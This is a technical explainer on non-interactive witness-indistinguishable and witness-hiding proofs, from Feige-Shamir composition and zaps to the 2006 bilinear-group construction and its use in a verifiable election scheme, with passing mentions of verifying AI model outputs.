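An election authority or an AI provider would publish many proofs, which an observer could study together. Feige and Shamir show that WI still holds in this setting. Suppose a prover makes 1,000 proofs, and the adversary supplies a left witness and a right witness for each statement. The prover uses either all the left witnesses or all the right ones. Suppose also that the adversary answers "left" 10 percentage points more often in one case than in the other.

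If we change the witnesses from left to right one proof at a time, the adversary's behaviour shifts by 10 points over 1,000 steps, so at least one step shifts it by 0.01 points or more. Only one proof changes at that step. Someone attacking that proof alone could produce the other 999, since the adversary knows all the witnesses and the prover's program is efficient, and would then have a small but real advantage. As long as the number of proofs grows no faster than a polynomial, this advantage is too large to be negligible, and WI excludes it. The argument also covers interactive protocols that run at the same time, with their messages interleaved in any order, and one-message proofs that share a random string.

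Unlike witness indistinguishability, zero-knowledge can fail when a protocol is run more than once at the same time. Feige and Shamir construct a zero-knowledge protocol in which the prover knows the secret exponent w that turns g into x. The verifier first guesses w and reports whether the guess was correct. If it reports failure, as it almost always will, the prover proves in zero-knowledge that it knows w. If it reports success, the verifier must prove in zero-knowledge that it knows w, and the prover then sends w. A single run reveals nothing new, because only a verifier who already knows w can obtain it. But a dishonest verifier can start two runs at once, reporting failure in run A and success in run B. It then forwards the prover's messages from run A to the prover in run B, who accepts the proof and sends w.

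No other exponent below the usual limit turns g into x, so w is the only witness. This protocol is therefore trivially WI, for the reason given above, and so are the two runs together. The composition theorem applies to them but does not protect w. The theorem is useful when there are several witnesses. For example, the colouring protocol needs 120,000 messages if its 40,000 rounds run one after another, but only three if they all run in parallel. The parallel version is still WI, although nobody can show that it is still zero-knowledge.

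### The OR technique

When a claim s has only one witness, the usual remedy is to prove "s or t" instead, where t is some other claim, such as the one about σ in the system by Bellare and colleagues. The technique goes back to *Multiple Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge Proofs Based on a Single Random String* (Feige, Lapidot and Shamir, 1990). At the time, a random string could support only a few zero-knowledge proofs before the guarantee failed. Their transformation starts from a system that is zero-knowledge for one proof. That system is also WI, and it remains WI when many proofs use the same string. Adding a suitable t makes those proofs zero-knowledge too.

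The claim t must meet two competing requirements. A cheater must not have a witness for t, because that witness would let them prove "s or t" when s is false. But t must not be obviously false either, because then "s or t" would have exactly the same witnesses as s, and replacing s with "s or t" would achieve nothing.

A shared string can reconcile the two. In the version Kuykendall and Zhandry describe, the string is a perfectly binding commitment to 0, and t is the claim that it is a commitment to 1. In the ElGamal example with remainders after division by 23, committing to 0 with r = 3 gives (5^3, 5^0 × 8^3), which is (10, 6). Committing to 1 with the same r gives (10, 7). If the published string is (10, 6), t is false, so an accepted proof establishes s with certainty, whereas a random σ leaves a tiny chance of error.

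If the string were (10, 7) instead, t would be true, with r = 3 as its witness. WI would then guarantee that a proof made from the secret witness for s looks like a proof made from r, and a proof made from r contains nothing about the secret. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can tell which of the two strings is in use. So an honest proof under (10, 6) reveals nothing about the secret that an efficient test could detect, because such a test could also be used to tell the two strings apart. The witness r exists only in this thought experiment, so no cheater can use it.

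One of the repairs by Boyle and colleagues relies on a similar switch. It replaces ElGamal in the mix-net with a "lossy" encryption scheme, whose ordinary keys look just like a second kind of key under which a ciphertext doesn't determine the vote. Their other repair adds dummy votes before the shuffle and removes them afterwards. The election design by Iovino and colleagues encrypts each vote three times to create spare witnesses.

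Sometimes t can be openly true, provided that only the honest prover has a witness for it. Feige and Shamir use this in a signature scheme. The signer has two secret keys, i and j, for a function f whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and publishes commitments to both keys. To sign a message m, the signer publishes f_i(m), f_j(m) and a WI proof that at least one of them is correct. If the scheme used only i, the statement being proved could have a single witness, and the proof might reveal the key. With two keys, signatures whose proofs use j look the same as signatures whose proofs use i. A forger who could learn to compute f_i for a new message could therefore also do so from signatures whose proofs never used i, which would contradict the assumption that f_i is unpredictable without the key.

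Without a trusted string, someone still has to choose t. Kuykendall and Zhandry observe that neither party can do so alone. A dishonest prover would choose a true t and keep its witness. A dishonest verifier would choose a false t, and the thought experiment works only if t is true.

### Witness hiding

Feige and Shamir also defined a guarantee that is meaningful even when a statement has only one witness. A proof system is *witness hiding* if seeing a proof does not help anyone find a witness. In the game that defines this, a challenger draws a statement and a witness at random from a distribution for which witnesses are hard to find. The adversary receives the statement and a proof, and wins by producing any valid witness, whether or not it is the prover's. A proof that prints the factors of 8,633 fails this test, but one that reveals only a few digits of a factor may still pass, because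 the definition protects only complete witnesses.

WI implies witness hiding when the witnesses are independent enough. Among remainders after division by 77, the number 16 has four square roots: 4, 18, 59 and 73. Any two that do not add up to 77 reveal its factors. For example, 18 − 4 = 14, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Suppose an adversary could extract a square root from a WI proof that one exists. Somebody who wants to factor 77 could pick a number at random, say 4, square it, and give the adversary a proof that the result has a square root. The proof does not show which root was used to make it, so half the time the adversary will return 18 or 59, which reveals the factors. Extracting a root is therefore about as hard as factoring.

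The proof about the leaked memo has the same protection. If an adversary could extract one of the two secret keys from it 1% of the time, then someone who wanted Alice's key could generate a new key pair in place of Bob's, use its secret key to prove the claim, and obtain Alice's key about 0.5% of the time. Feige and Shamir generalize this by pairing each statement with a second, independently drawn one and proving that at least one of the two is true. This gives witness hiding in a fixed number of messages, assuming only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. But witness hiding, unlike WI, can fail when proofs run side by side, as the two-run protocol shows. Designers therefore establish WI for the combined proofs first, then derive witness hiding from it.

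This does not help an election authority or anyone else who has a particular statement with only one witness. Kuykendall and Zhandry looked for witness hiding in one or two messages for such cases, and reanalysed a two-message scheme that Pass published in 2003. The verifier picks a random r and sends b = f(r), where f is a one-way function. The prover commits to a witness and sends a NIWI proof that the commitment contains either a witness for s or an input that f maps to b. Such an input always exists, so the commitment is needed to stop a cheating prover, who would have to commit to an actual input and would therefore have inverted f.

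This scheme is only computationally sound. It requires NIWIs and a one-way function that withstands an attacker with enough time to break the commitment. Pass's analysis also required witnesses to be hard to find even in slightly more than polynomial time. Kuykendall and Zhandry need only ordinary hardness (against attackers who may have some advice built into their programs) if the verifier sends b before it learns s. They also suggest computing b with a hash function, which leaves a single message. But some input maps to that fixed b, and a cheater who knows it can prove anything.

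For a one-message scheme with perfect soundness, they fix a false claim t for each length of statement. They argue that suitable claims exist but cannot identify them. If t were true, its witness would allow the usual thought experiment, and the proofs would hide the witness for s. An attack on the scheme therefore shows that t is false. If there were an attack for every false t, the attacks would be short, checkable certificates of falsity for a class of claims that most complexity theorists believe have none. For statements with a unique witness, they also propose a scheme in which the prover picks t and attaches a certificate that it is false. They show that breaking this scheme would give a weak form of *witness encryption*, which lets a sender encrypt a message so that anyone who can solve a given puzzle can read it.

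Ilango gave the first one-message witness-hiding proofs with perfect soundness, no setup, and programs that someone can write down once suitable formulas are known. They follow from his effectively zero-knowledge construction and need the same assumptions. The prover may depend on the distribution of the statements, and Ilango conjectures that no single prover works for all distributions. A statement could contain, in a part that doesn't affect its truth, a scrambled program that outputs the witness when given an acceptable proof of the statement, so anyone who received a proof could use the program to recover the witness.

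Witness hiding can also fail because of what the verifier has to look up. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, consider claims that only an outside source can settle, such as a claim to have a molecule that passes m laboratory tests. They model the test results as a table of random bits with 2^m rows, one for each possible molecule, and a witness is a row that contains only zeros. A cheater can pick any row, pretend that it is all zeros and otherwise follow the honest prover's program. The verifier can detect the lie only by looking up that row in the real table, and it can't do that without learning which molecule the row represents. This problem remains however many messages the prover and verifier exchange, even if soundness has to hold only against efficient cheaters.

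If the laboratory signs its results, however, Chiesa and colleagues can give a zero-knowledge argument for every claim of this kind, though the verifier has to trust the laboratory. The argument assumes only that there are hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Their impossibility result does not apply to a claim about what a fixed program computes from committed data, because that claim involves no outside source.

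### Hiding parts of a witness

Feige and Shamir left open whether WI proofs hide partial information, such as single bits of a witness. Lou and colleagues describe a borrower who has a signed credit report and wants to prove to a lender that the score is above 750. The report also contains the borrower's date of birth, address and social security number. A witness-hiding proof stops the lender from reconstructing the whole report but might reveal the social security number.

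Their remedy, *witness semantic security*, requires that if nobody can feasibly work out the value of any given function of the witness from the statement alone, nobody can feasibly do so from the statement and the proof together. This protects the social security number, because knowing that someone's score is above 750 does not help anyone guess it. The definition also implies WI. If an adversary could distinguish proofs made with witness v from proofs made with witness w, it could predict the witness's bit at the first position where v and w differ, and that bit is a function of the witness.

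This definition protects only the witness the prover used, so a proof that meets it could still help someone find a different witness. Lou and colleagues therefore add a *verifiable* version, which covers all valid witnesses but only those functions whose claimed values anyone can check efficiently. Witness hiding is the special case in which the function returns the entire witness. The verifiable version cannot protect a single bit that is 0 in some witnesses and 1 in others, because either guess would be correct.

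They achieve both versions with two messages, and the verifier can publish its message once and reuse it for many proofs. The construction assumes that solving certain systems of linear equations with small errors (the "learning with errors" problem) takes nearly exponential time. It follows Pass's scheme, except that every string the verifier could send has an input that f maps to it. Even a dishonest verifier therefore cannot make the added claim false, so a second witness always exists and the privacy argument always holds. The construction gives up perfect soundness, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find that input and use it to prove a false statement.

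## How a one-message proof without setup is built

Ilango's construction and most of the witness-hiding schemes start from a NIWI. Cryptographers developed NIWIs between 2000 and 2006. They began with a two-message proof, removed its first message by making an unusual assumption, and then found a new construction that doesn't need that assumption.

### Zaps

In 2000 Dwork and Naor, in *Zaps and Their Applications*, reduced witness-indistinguishable proofs from three messages to two. They started from a zero-knowledge proof with a shared random string. Since neither party can safely choose the string alone, their protocol lets both contribute, but gives the prover much less freedom:

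1. The verifier sends m random strings B1, …, Bm, each as long as the shared string.
2. The prover picks a single random string C and combines it with each B to get σ1, …, σm. Each bit of σj is 1 where Bj and C differ, and 0 where they agree.
3. The prover sends C and m proofs of the same statement, one under each σj.
4. The verifier accepts if all m proofs pass.

Suppose that statements are 1,000 bits long, the strings are 10,000 bits long, and each false statement has an acceptable proof under at most one in 2^100 strings. For one false statement and one choice of C, the strings σ1, …, σm are random and independent, so the chance that all of them allow a false proof is at most 2^(−100m). A cheater can choose among 2^1,000 statements and 2^10,000 values of C, which gives 2^11,000 combinations. With m = 111, the chance that at least one combination works is at most 2^11,000 × 2^(−11,100)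 = 2^(−100). This bound holds however much computing power the cheater has.

Because C is random, each string σj is random no matter how the verifier chose Bj, so each proof taken alone is witness-indistinguishable. Changing the witness in one proof at a time, as in Feige and Shamir's composition argument, shows that all m proofs together are also witness-indistinguishable.

Dwork and Naor call such a protocol a *zap*. The verifier's message consists of random bits and doesn't depend on the statement, so the verifier can publish it once and use it for every later proof. Call a first message perfect if no false statement of the given length has an acceptable proof under it. A random first message fails to be perfect with probability below 1, so at least one perfect message must exist. If the prover's and verifier's programs both contained that message, the prover could send a single message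 and the soundness would be perfect. But this argument gives no way to find a perfect message. Because one exists, Dwork and Naor thought it unlikely that anyone would prove two messages necessary.

### Removing the first message

*Derandomization in Cryptography* (Barak, Ong and Vadhan, 2005; first version 2003) replaces the one perfect first message with a list. For every false statement, the list must contain at least one first message under which that statement has no acceptable proof, though different false statements may rely on different entries. The prover computes the list and answers every entry, and the verifier computes the same list and checks every answer. A proof of a false statement therefore fails on at least one entry. The witness stays hidden because a zap is witness-indistinguishable under any first message, even when the prover answers many at once.

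The list comes from a *hitting set generator*, a deterministic program whose output is certain to include a member of every large set that a certain kind of test can recognise. Here the test is whether any reply would make the verifier accept a false statement under a given first message. Its complexity depends on the verifier's running time, which the designer fixes in advance, and not on the cheater's computing power. The generator can therefore run for longer than the test, whereas random-looking strings in cryptography normally have to withstand attackers who have more time than the generator had. Complexity theorists know how to build generators of the kind needed here under a general assumption about computation. They assume that some problems that take exponential time to solve still need circuits of exponential size, even if the circuits receive the most helpful hints possible.

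Barak and colleagues consider this assumption plausible because it is a stronger form of the common belief that some very long computations have results no short proof can certify. Their proof system was the first to keep anything about the witness secret while having the form of a textbook proof: one message, no setup and a check that uses no randomness.

However, soundness now depends on the assumption behind the generator. If the list missed some false statement, that statement would have an acceptable proof. Secrecy depends on a separate assumption, that *trapdoor permutations* exist. These are functions that rearrange a set and that nobody can feasibly reverse without a secret key. Groth and colleagues also point out that the assumption behind the generator is hard to refute, because even if it were false, there might be no program anyone could run to show it.

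### Bilinear maps and linear tuples

The construction that Groth and colleagues published in 2006 has unconditional soundness and much shorter proofs. It works in a *bilinear group*. The elements of the group are the powers g^0, g^1, …, g^(p−1) of a single element g, where p is a large prime. Multiplying two elements adds their exponents modulo p, and nobody can feasibly recover the exponent from an element. The group comes with a *bilinear map* e, which takes two elements and returns an element of a second group:

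e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab)

The map lets anyone multiply two hidden exponents without learning either. The result can't be multiplied again this way, because it lies in the second group, which has no such map. Boneh and Franklin gave an example of a bilinear group on the elliptic curve y² = x³ + 1.

The same map makes ElGamal encryption insecure in these groups. ElGamal hides a vote only if nobody can tell whether three elements g^a, g^b and g^d satisfy d = ab, and anyone with the map can check this by comparing e(g^a, g^b) with e(g, g^d). Groth and colleagues therefore use a variant with one more element, which Boneh, Boyen and Shacham introduced in 2004. Let f = g^x and h = g^y for random exponents x and y. A *linear tuple* is a triple (f^r, h^s, g^(r+s)). Under the *Decision Linear assumption*, no efficient program can distinguish a random linear tuple from a triple (f^r, h^s, g^d) in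 which d is random.

Every triple of group elements has the form (f^a, h^b, g^c) for exactly one choice of a, b and c. The *excess* of the triple is c − a − b modulo p, and the triple is linear exactly when its excess is 0. Multiplying two triples entry by entry adds their excesses. The Decision Linear assumption is that nobody can feasibly tell a triple with excess 0 from one with a random excess.

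### A commitment with two modes

The commitment scheme has a triple (u, v, w) among its public parameters. To commit to a number m, the prover picks random r and s and publishes

(u^m × f^r, v^m × h^s, w^m × g^(r+s)).

The second factors add nothing to the excess, so the excess of the commitment is m times the excess of (u, v, w). If (u, v, w) is linear, the commitment has excess 0 for every m, and the scheme is perfectly hiding. If (u, v, w) is not linear, different values of m give different excesses, so the scheme is perfectly binding.

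For example, with p = 101, the triple (u, v, w) = (f^7, h^12, g^19) is linear because 7 + 12 = 19. A commitment to 1 with r = 5 and s = 20 is (f^12, h^32, g^44). A commitment to 0 with r = 12 and s = 32 is the same triple, so nobody can tell which value it contains. Multiplying w by g changes the parameters to (f^7, h^12, g^20), which have excess 1 because 20 is one more than 7 + 12. The commitment to 1 with r = 5 and s = 20 then becomes (f^12, h^32, g^45). Its excess is also 1, so no commitment to 0 can equal it.

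Under the Decision Linear assumption, and with a realistic p, nobody can feasibly tell which mode the parameters are in. An earlier system by Groth and colleagues also had two modes, but its binding parameters were extremely rare. In the new system, only about one triple in p is linear, and therefore hiding, and multiplying w by g always turns a hiding triple into a binding one.

### From a statement to a list of small claims

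The prover first expresses the statement as a circuit of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. NAND gates can form any digital circuit, so every NP statement can take the form "some input makes this circuit output 1", where that input is the witness.

The prover runs the circuit and commits to the bit on every wire. For the output wire it uses (u, v, w) itself, which is a commitment to 1 with r = s = 0, so the verifier can see that the output is 1. It remains to prove that every other commitment contains a 0 or a 1 and that every gate has the right output. For a gate with input bits b0 and b1 and output bit b2, one piece of arithmetic covers all eight cases:

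| b0 | b1 | b2 | b0 + b1 + 2·b2 − 2 | Is b2 = NAND(b0, b1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

The gate is correct exactly when the sum is 0 or 1. Multiplying commitments adds their contents, so the verifier can compute a commitment to the sum without knowing the bits. It multiplies together the two input commitments and the square of the output commitment, then divides by the square of (u, v, w). So for each wire and each gate, the prover only has to prove that a commitment contains 0 or 1.

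A commitment c contains 0 if c is linear, and 1 if c divided by (u, v, w) is linear. To prove that c contains 0 or 1, the prover must therefore show that at least one of these two triples is linear, without revealing which.

### Proving that one of two triples is linear

Let A and B be the excesses of the two triples. Because p is prime, A × B is 0 only if A or B is 0, so proving that the product is 0 is enough. A equals a1 + a2 + a3, where a1 and a2 are the negatives of the triple's first two exponents and a3 is the third exponent. B equals b1 + b2 + b3, defined in the same way. A × B is then the sum of the nine products ai × bj.

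The proof uses group elements whose exponents form a table with three rows and three columns. The prover sends two rows, and the verifier computes the third so that every column adds up to 0. If the first triple is linear, the entry in row i and column j is ai × bj, and the columns add up to 0 because a1 + a2 + a3 = 0. The verifier uses the bilinear map to check that the diagonal entries are right and that each pair of mirror-image entries has the right sum. If these checks pass, all nine entries add up to A × B. They also add up to 0 because every column does, so A × B must be 0.

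Take a = (1, 2, −3) and b = (4, −1, −3), which both add up to 0. A prover who uses a as the witness gets the table on the left, and one who uses b gets its mirror image on the right:

| | From a | | | From b | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 4 | 8 | −12 |
| 8 | −2 | −6 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| −12 | 3 | 9 | −3 | −6 | 9 |

To hide the difference, the prover picks a random t, adds it to three off-diagonal entries and subtracts it from their mirror images, in a pattern that leaves every column sum unchanged. With t = −9, the right-hand table becomes identical to the left-hand one. Since every t is equally likely, the two witnesses produce exactly the same distribution of proofs, so even someone with unlimited computing power cannot tell which witness was used.

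The prover has this choice of witness only when both triples are linear, as they are in hiding mode, where every commitment is linear. In binding mode only one triple is linear, and the secrecy of the bit depends on the Decision Linear assumption.

### The prover picks the parameters

If an honest party publishes binding parameters, this system is already a perfectly sound zero-knowledge proof with a CRS. A prover who picked the parameters alone could choose a linear triple, whose commitments fix nothing, and prove any statement at all. Groth and colleagues let the prover pick the parameters anyway, but require two proofs:

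1. The prover generates a bilinear group, f, h and a linear triple (u, v, w).
2. It proves the statement under (u, v, w).
3. It proves the same statement again under (u, v, wg), where the last entry is w multiplied by g.
4. It sends the parameters and both proofs as a single message.

The verifier checks that the group is a genuine bilinear group, that neither f nor h equals 1, and that both proofs pass.

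The excess of (u, v, wg) is one more than the excess of (u, v, w), so they cannot both be 0, and at least one of the two triples is binding. Under that triple, each commitment contains exactly one value. The wire proofs show that this value is 0 or 1, the gate proofs show that every gate is correct, and the output is 1. The commitments therefore contain an input that makes the circuit output 1, so the statement is true. This argument holds however much computing power the prover has, so soundness is perfect.

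The argument depends on the verifier's other checks. If f were 1, f^r would be 1 for every r, and a cheater could pass off non-linear triples as linear. If p were not prime, A × B could be 0 without A or B being 0, just as 2 × 3 is 0 modulo 6.

The requirement that stops a prover from cheating also stops a simulator from faking both proofs. Someone who knows the exponents of a linear triple can fake the proof under that triple without a witness, but not the proof under the other triple. The double proof is therefore not zero-knowledge, as Goldreich and Oren's theorem implies.

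### Why the witness stays hidden

An honest prover makes (u, v, w) hiding, which leaves (u, v, wg) binding. The second proof thus contains the prover's witness in commitments that have only one possible content. To show that an observer still cannot tell witness A from witness B, Groth and colleagues move from one to the other through a series of imaginary experiments, which cryptographers call *hybrids*:

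| Hybrid | (u, v, w) | (u, v, wg) | Witness in first proof | Witness in second proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hiding | binding | A | A |
| 2 | hiding | binding | B | A |
| 3 | binding | hiding | B | A |
| 4 | binding | hiding | B | B |
| 5 | hiding | binding | B | B |

Hybrid 1 is the honest prover with witness A, and hybrid 5 is the honest prover with witness B.

Only the witness in the first proof changes between hybrids 1 and 2. That proof uses hiding parameters, so its distribution is exactly the same for both witnesses. The same reasoning applies between hybrids 3 and 4, where the second proof uses hiding parameters.

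Between hybrids 2 and 3, the witnesses stay the same and the excess of (u, v, w) changes from 0 to −1. The last step changes the excess back to 0. An observer who noticed either change could tell linear triples from non-linear ones, which the Decision Linear assumption rules out. Each of these two steps passes through a random triple and so uses the assumption twice. An observer's advantage in telling A from B is therefore at most about four times the best advantage anyone has against the assumption.

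The prover never runs hybrids 2 to 4. They matter only because a noticeable difference between hybrids 1 and 5 would have to appear at one of the four steps between them.

### The size of a proof

A wire commitment has 3 group elements. The proof that it contains a bit has 6, and the proof for the gate that feeds the wire has another 6. That makes 15 elements per gate, and the double proof brings it to 30. Each input bit of the circuit adds 18 across the two proofs, since its wire has a commitment and a bit proof but no gate proof.

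The verifier evaluates the bilinear map 18 times to check each proof that one of two triples is linear. Each gate involves four such proofs, so a straightforward verifier needs 72 evaluations per gate.

The proof grows in proportion to the circuit. At 200 bytes per element, which is realistic for the curve above, a circuit with a million gates needs a proof of about 6 gigabytes. Groth and colleagues still described this as a significant improvement on all earlier zaps, whose provers had to repeat an already long zero-knowledge proof many times. A language model has so many gates that the proof would be impractically large unless designers find a more compact way to express the computation.

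### Proofs without a circuit

Much of the overhead comes from turning a statement into single bits. In *Efficient Non-interactive Proof Systems for Bilinear Groups*, Groth and Sahai (2007) avoid this by proving equations about group elements and exponents directly. A typical claim is that three commitments contain numbers a, b and c with c = ab.

Under the Decision Linear assumption, each committed number takes 3 group elements and each arithmetic equation of this kind takes 6, for a total of 15 for the whole claim. With a different kind of bilinear group and a different assumption, the total falls to 10. By contrast, schoolbook multiplication of two 256-bit numbers starts with 65,536 single-bit products. At one gate each, these products alone would need about two million group elements in the 2006 construction.

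The amount an equation adds to the proof's size does not depend on how many variables it contains. Groth and Sahai estimate that, for very small statements, their proofs contain tens of group elements where an earlier method by Groth needed thousands. The reduction is greatest for statements about encryption and signatures in the same group, because those are already equations of the right form. To prove a statement that compares numbers or cuts off their last digits, the prover still has to break the numbers into bits.

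Groth–Sahai proofs need a CRS, which comes in the same two indistinguishable forms, one giving perfect soundness and the other perfect witness indistinguishability. Later work has used Groth–Sahai proofs to build setup-free proofs that are a constant factor shorter than the 2006 ones.

### Proving knowledge of a witness

Soundness guarantees only that a witness exists. This guarantee is of little use when a provider has committed to its model with a short digest, because even for a wrong output, there almost certainly exist weights that match the digest and produce that output. A useful proof would have to show that the provider knows such weights. A system with this property is called an *argument of knowledge*, which means that an efficient program with access to the prover's internal workings can extract a witness from any efficient prover that succeeds.

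In 2018, cryptographers added this property to the 2006 construction, again by doubling. The prover makes two complete setup-free proofs with separate parameters. In the first proof, the exponents x0 and y0 used to generate f and h form a decryption key for the commitments under that proof's binding triple, and x1 and y1 do the same in the second. The prover also publishes the four elements with exponents x0·x1, x0·y1, y0·x1 and y0·y1.

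The construction relies on Bellare and colleagues' strong assumption that anyone who produces g^a, g^b and g^(ab) must know a or b. Applied to all four products, it implies that the prover knows both x0 and y0, or both x1 and y1. Either pair opens one set of commitments and reveals the witness. The proof takes about 60 elements per gate. Its ordinary soundness is still perfect, but the guarantee that the prover knows a witness holds only if the assumption does.

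Ananth, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Homomorphic NIZK and NIWI Proofs*, constructed setup-free proofs that can be combined. Given proofs about the outputs of several circuits, anyone can produce a proof about a function of those outputs without knowing the witnesses. The combined proof looks just like a fresh one. The construction relies on a new assumption about bilinear groups.

### A proof made from a scrambled program

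*ZAPs and Non-Interactive Witness Indistinguishability from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2015) uses an indistinguishability obfuscator and witness encryption instead of bilinear groups. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* scrambles a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour it started from. Witness encryption lets someone decrypt a message only with a witness for the statement s.

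The basic proof of a statement s is an obfuscated decryption program with the witness inside. The verifier encrypts a random message to s, runs the program on the ciphertext and accepts if the message comes back. If s is false, no witness exists, so the program should fail. If s has two witnesses, the program decrypts the same messages with either one, so the obfuscator should hide which one is inside.

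This simple version is insecure. In the natural form of witness encryption, a ciphertext is a program that takes a witness as input. A dishonest verifier can submit a program that just returns its input, and the proof will then reveal the witness. Bitansky and Paneth therefore require the verifier to attach a zap showing either that the ciphertext is genuine or that it gives the same result on two values the prover has committed to. Either guarantee rules out ciphertexts that would distinguish the two witnesses.

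Because the verifier's check is random, a one-message proof can have statistical soundness, and this construction does. A cheater with unlimited time could search all programs of the permitted size for one that decrypts without a witness, but none exists if the encryption is secure. If the encryption is insecure, such a program may exist, in which case soundness fails along with secrecy.

### The search for a quantum-resistant version

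A large quantum computer could recover the exponents in a bilinear group, which would break the secrecy of the 2006 construction. Cryptographers usually base replacements on lattice problems, such as learning with errors.

One possible route returns to Dwork and Naor's zap and the list of first messages. *A Hidden-Bits Approach to Black-Box Statistical ZAPs from LWE* points out that Dwork and Naor's method needs a zero-knowledge proof that is statistically sound and whose shared string is uniformly random. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) cites two 2019 results based on learning with errors, each of which meets one of these requirements. One system is statistically sound, but its string has a special structure that would be lost when mixed with the prover's C. The other uses a uniformly random string but is only computationally sound, so the argument that counts all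 possible choices of C no longer works.

Bradley and colleagues build a two-message zap from learning with errors by letting the prover change the verifier's string in only a limited number of ways. The zap hides the witness even from an observer with unlimited computing power, but it is sound only against efficient provers. Barak and colleagues' technique for removing the first message cannot turn it into a perfectly sound NIWI, because the technique needs first messages under which no false statement has an accepted proof.

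The other route is to use Bitansky and Paneth's construction with a quantum-resistant obfuscator. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, note that the obfuscators with the best-founded assumptions are insecure against quantum computers, and they propose one based on lattices. A quantum-resistant obfuscator would not be enough by itself, because Bitansky and Paneth's proof also needs one-way permutations. The candidates they mention rely on the hardness of factoring or discrete logarithms, and a quantum computer could solve both. Bitansky and Paneth leave open whether an ordinary one-way function would be enough.

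Ilango's effectively zero-knowledge proofs inherit this gap, and Krajíček, writing in July 2026, still counts perfectly sound NIWIs among the assumptions behind them.

### What a broken assumption would expose

Under the binding triple of a 2006-style proof, the commitment on a wire is linear exactly when the wire carries a 0. Anyone who found an efficient way to recognise linear tuples could therefore read every wire in the circuit, including the input wires that hold the witness. The attack would work on old proofs as well as new ones, and the prover could not withdraw a proof that others had already copied.

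The same attacker would gain nothing as a prover, because recognising linear tuples doesn't help anyone give both (u, v, w) and (u, v, wg) an excess of 0. Every statement with an accepted proof would still be true, whether the proof was made before or after the discovery.

Other constructions fail differently when their assumptions are wrong. In Barak and colleagues' system, breaking the trapdoor permutation exposes the witness but leaves soundness intact. If the system's assumption about exponential-time problems is wrong, however, someone could prove false statements. The zap by Bradley and colleagues fails in the opposite way to the 2006 construction: if learning with errors turns out to be easy, old proofs still hide the witness, but new ones may not show that a statement is true.

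Which failure is worse depends on how long the secret matters. A model's weights may have little commercial value after twenty years, but a voter may still want their vote kept secret. If an election authority chooses perfect soundness, the secrecy of its ballots depends on the assumption for as long as copies of the proofs exist.

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 named no algorithms, and nothing in it suggests that the weaknesses they found affect the Decision Linear assumption. Someone who secretly broke the assumption could read the witnesses in published proofs for years without anyone noticing, but could not forge a proof.

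## An election whose tally cannot be faked

An election authority that counts encrypted votes has to prove its result without revealing its decryption keys. A zero-knowledge proof would do this, but it needs a shared string, which the authority must not generate because whoever generates it can forge proofs. In a 2005 survey of voting protocols, Lipmaa asked whether witness-indistinguishable proofs without setup could replace zero-knowledge proofs. Iovino and colleagues answered yes in a 2016 preprint, using the NIWI that Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai had published ten years earlier. They call the resulting guarantee *perfect universal verifiability*, which means that anyone can check the tally and the probability that a false one escapes detection is exactly 0.

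If the authority had only one key pair, the decryption key would be the only witness for its claim about the result, so witness indistinguishability would not protect the key. The scheme therefore gives the authority several keys, so that its claim has several witnesses.

### The five programs

A voting scheme, as Iovino and colleagues define it, consists of five programs:

1. *Setup.* The authority generates a public key, which it publishes, and a secret key.
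2. *Cast.* A voter turns a vote into a ballot, using the public key and their number on the voter list, and posts the ballot on a public bulletin board.
3. *VerifyBallot.* Anyone can check whether a ballot is acceptable. A blank entry takes the place of each rejected ballot and each missing one.
4. *EvalTally.* The authority uses its secret key to compute the tally and a proof that the tally is right.
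5. *VerifyTally.* Anyone can check the tally and its proof against the public key and the ballots.

The two checking programs use no randomness, so everyone who runs them on the same data gets the same answer. The tally can be a sum of yes votes or any other function that a reasonably small circuit computes. It must return an error when every entry is blank, and only then.

### What the definition demands

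The definition of verifiability has two parts, and both must hold for every public key, even one a dishonest authority made up. First, for any set of posted ballots, there must be a fixed list of votes such that every tally VerifyTally accepts is the correct result for that list. Second, the authority must count honest voters as they voted. If three honest voters post ballots for yes and the tally is the number of yes votes, no total below 3 can pass.

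Neither part forces the authority to publish a result. If it refuses to count, the public has no result rather than a false one.

A useless scheme could satisfy this definition. Suppose VerifyBallot accepted even garbage ballots, and VerifyTally never accepted an error as the result. No false tally would pass, but one garbage ballot might leave an honest authority without a tally it could prove. Iovino and colleagues therefore also require that an honest authority can always prove its tally, whatever ballots have passed VerifyBallot. They point out that some earlier work on definitions overlooked this problem.

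### Three keys and a commitment

The public key contains three separate encryption keys and a perfectly binding commitment Z to the number 1. The scheme can encrypt votes with the variant of ElGamal whose ciphertexts are triples (f^a, h^b, g^c). In a yes/no election, the vote is the triple's excess, c − a − b, which is 0 for no and 1 for yes. For example, (f^5, h^20, g^25) is a no and (f^5, h^20, g^26) is a yes. Someone who knows how f and h were generated from g can read the vote. Each public key has only one decryption key, so every ciphertext, even one made up by a dishonest voter, has only one decryption.

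A voter encrypts the same vote under all three keys and attaches a NIWI proof that either the three ciphertexts contain the same valid vote or Z is a commitment to 0. If the authority is honest, Z is a commitment to 1, so perfect soundness guarantees that the three ciphertexts in every accepted ballot contain the same valid vote.

The authority decrypts the ciphertexts under keys 1 and 2 and computes the tally from each set. It then makes a NIWI proof that it generated two of the three keys properly and that the votes under each of those two keys give the published tally. The proof does not reveal which two keys those are.

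A design with fewer keys would not work. The privacy argument requires at least one key that the tally proof does not use, and the verifiability argument requires any two possible proofs to share a key. With two keys, a proof that used both would leave none unused, and two proofs that used one key each might not share one.

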